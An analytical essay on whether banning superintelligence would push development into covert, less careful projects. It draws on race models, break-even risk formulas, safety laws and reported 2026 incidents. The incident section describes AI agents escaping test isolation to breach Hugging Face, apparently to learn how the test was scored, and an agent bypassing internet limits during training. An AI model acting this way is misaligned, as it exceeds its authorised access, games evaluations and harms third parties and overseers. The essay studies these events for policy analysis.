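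A secret project has no customers to lose, and the law would punish it whether or not it was careful. A ban could restore some of the incentive to be careful by giving reckless evaders longer prison sentences than careful evaders. However, neither lawsuits nor prison sentences do much to prevent a disaster that no courts would survive.

### Why a covert project might take more care

A ban that stopped most developers would also end most of the race between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time for research on controlling AI and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Racing would also encourage secrecy. Some of the dangers that critics attribute to a ban would therefore exist even without a ban.

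A covert project with few chips would progress slowly, which would give it more time to study each model. But safety tests also need chips, and a team with very few may prefer to use them to make its model more capable.

Fear of exposure could also encourage care. An AI that got onto the internet and damaged someone else's computers might reveal the project, so its developers would have a strong reason to keep it isolated. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet government moved its anthrax production somewhere more remote. But this fear encourages developers to prevent only the failures that outsiders would notice. They would have no extra reason to look for a fault that stays hidden until the AI is too powerful to stop, and they would want to cover up any accident they survive.

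A government that builds AI to gain power presumably wants the AI to obey it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this interest and concludes that a moratorium can suit a state when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs the expected benefit of supremacy. A government that agreed would have little reason to cheat. The governments that did cheat would therefore tend to be those that thought the danger small or the benefit enormous, and the same selection affects private recruits. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

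### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the conflict between speed and safety into a short mathematical model. There are n teams, and each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

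The team with the highest score builds the AI. The result is a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team builds a safe AI, each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

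Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it has a 1 in n chance of winning. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

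If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, while a larger μ improves it, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
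| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk, because a team that discovers a close rival has more reason to take fewer precautions. Reducing enmity lowers the risk a great deal. With five teams and no information about capabilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

The model does little to support the claim that a ban makes the remaining developers careless. A team that knew it was alone would win whatever it did, so it would choose complete safety. But all the teams in the model have the same values and dislike disaster equally. The critics argue that a ban changes who takes part, and the model leaves that out. It also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough.

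### Rivals that nobody can see

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows how many other teams there are, but a government running a covert project under a ban would have to guess.

The model can be extended to two governments that each think there is a chance q that the other has a covert project too. Neither knows any capability. Cutting safety helps a government beat its rival only if the rival exists, so the gain shrinks to q × s × e ÷ μ. The government wins for certain if it is alone and half the time if it is not, so its chance of winning is 1 − q ÷ 2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

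s = μ × (2 − q) ÷ (2 × q × e)

When μ and e both equal 1, a government that is certain it has a rival accepts a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If it thinks the chance of a rival is 80 per cent (q = 0.8), it accepts a 25 per cent risk, and if it thinks the chance is two-thirds or less, it takes every precaution. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but suspicion can produce a race even when no rival exists.

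Good inspections could therefore make even a cheating government more careful by convincing it that nobody else was cheating, which would remove its reason to be reckless. This is consistent with the earlier result about information, because information encourages recklessness when it reveals that a rival is close.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another race model, firms see what their rivals have built only after a delay. The profits begin at the same time as the risk of disaster, which all the firms share. A covert project might never release its AI, and its rivals would then never see it. Using the AI internally could still cause a disaster, so the danger could begin long before anyone outside could react.

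### When a ban would raise the risk

Even if covert developers are less careful, a ban can still reduce the total risk, because they may never succeed. Let p be the chance that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the ban, r the chance of disaster if it does, and v the chance that visible developers would cause a disaster without a ban. The ban raises the risk only if:

p × r > v

If r is 30 per cent and v is 10 per cent, the ban would do more harm than good once a covert project's chance of success exceeded one third. The table gives the break-even point for other illustrative values.

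| Risk if a covert project succeeds | Risk from visible developers without a ban | Break-even chance of covert success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 83% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% |

Someone who believes visible developers would almost certainly keep control has good reason to fear even a small chance of covert success, as in the top row. Supporters of a ban usually hold a view closer to the bottom row. Scher and colleagues write that anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If nobody can yet make it safe, careful developers would fail almost as often as careless ones, so whether anyone builds it matters much more than who does.

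That reply depends on superintelligence being extremely hard to control. If it were fairly easy, even a hurried team might manage it. The developer's care matters most between these extremes, where careful work would probably succeed and careless work would probably fail. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows how hard it would be to control one.

For a covert project to succeed, somebody has to try, avoid discovery for long enough, and manage with the chips available. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of covert success, p, would be 12.5 per cent, well below one third. But three independent projects with those odds would together produce a 10.8 per cent chance of disaster, slightly more than the 10 per cent from visible developers. A ban therefore needs to limit the number of attempts as well as the size of each one.

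The formula assumes that visible developers pose no risk once a ban begins, although their existing models would remain. It also treats every covert project as a result of the ban, but a government might run a secret military project even without one. A fairer comparison would count that project both with and without a ban.

The formula also leaves out time. A ban could give researchers years to make AI safer, but Belrose fears that it could also end suddenly, after computers had become much cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, as she says it did between 2006 and 2021, it would grow 16-fold in ten years. Limits on chip production could slow this growth. Finally, the formula counts only AI disasters, so it omits the benefits that a ban would delay and the danger of war over enforcement. It also leaves out Kokotajlo's other concern, that even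 if a secret AI obeyed its makers, it would give a tiny group unprecedented power.

### How careful visible developers are

The 10 per cent used for visible developers is only an example, and their recent record suggests that we can't assume the figure is low.

Visible developers have legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds similar duties. None of these laws requires developers to prove that a model is safe before they train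 it.

Federal rules are weaker. In September 2026, six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Companies can also change their own promises. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

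Independent ratings of AI companies' safety have been poor. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, had a panel of experts grade seven AI companies for the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

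METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also published a report. OpenAI had meanwhile paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

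Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It then halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Although regulators and journalists were watching Anthropic closely, the public learned of the first breach about three months after it happened.

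The first pause at OpenAI did not solve the problem. On 20 September one of its agents got around limits on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause most work in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

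Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the attack did not prompt it.

These incidents are evidence that the risk from visible developers is not very low. Two of the leading companies repeatedly failed to contain their models, even though neither had yet built a superintelligence. But the incidents are weak evidence about how visible and covert projects compare, because nobody has a list of failures at covert ones.

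### Which corrections a covert project would lack

The table takes each step that helped to expose or correct the failures of 2026 and asks whether a covert project would have it.

| Correction | Who supplied it in 2026 | Would a covert project have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A victim notices the attack | Hugging Face | yes, if the AI reached outside computers |
| Somebody traces the attack to its source | OpenAI | yes internally, but outsiders might fail |
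| The developer tells the public | OpenAI and Anthropic | almost certainly not |
| Outsiders investigate | METR and Redwood Research | only after enforcers found the project |
| The developer pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic | only if its own leaders chose to |
| Officials demand answers | a Senate inquiry | not from officials outside the project |

A victim can report an attack without knowing who is behind it. Hugging Face did not need to know that OpenAI's agents were responsible before it warned the public. If a covert project's agents carried out a similar attack, the victim would still warn the public, but the developer could keep quiet and let people blame ordinary criminals. Investigators would then have to work without the developer's records or the help of its staff.

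Pausing would also be harder for a covert project. When OpenAI paused, it lost some time and delayed a product, but a covert project that paused would spend longer at risk of discovery. Its safety staff could not take their concerns to a regulator or a newspaper without ending the project and perhaps going to prison. Visible companies have offered outsiders more access since the incidents. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

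On the other hand, discovery would have a much stronger effect on a covert project. Regulators let OpenAI and Anthropic continue after their failures, whereas enforcers who traced an attack to an illegal project could shut it down. Enforcement would work well against a private group in a country that wanted to uphold the ban. If a government owned the project, other countries would have to prove where the attack came from and then decide what they were willing to do about it.
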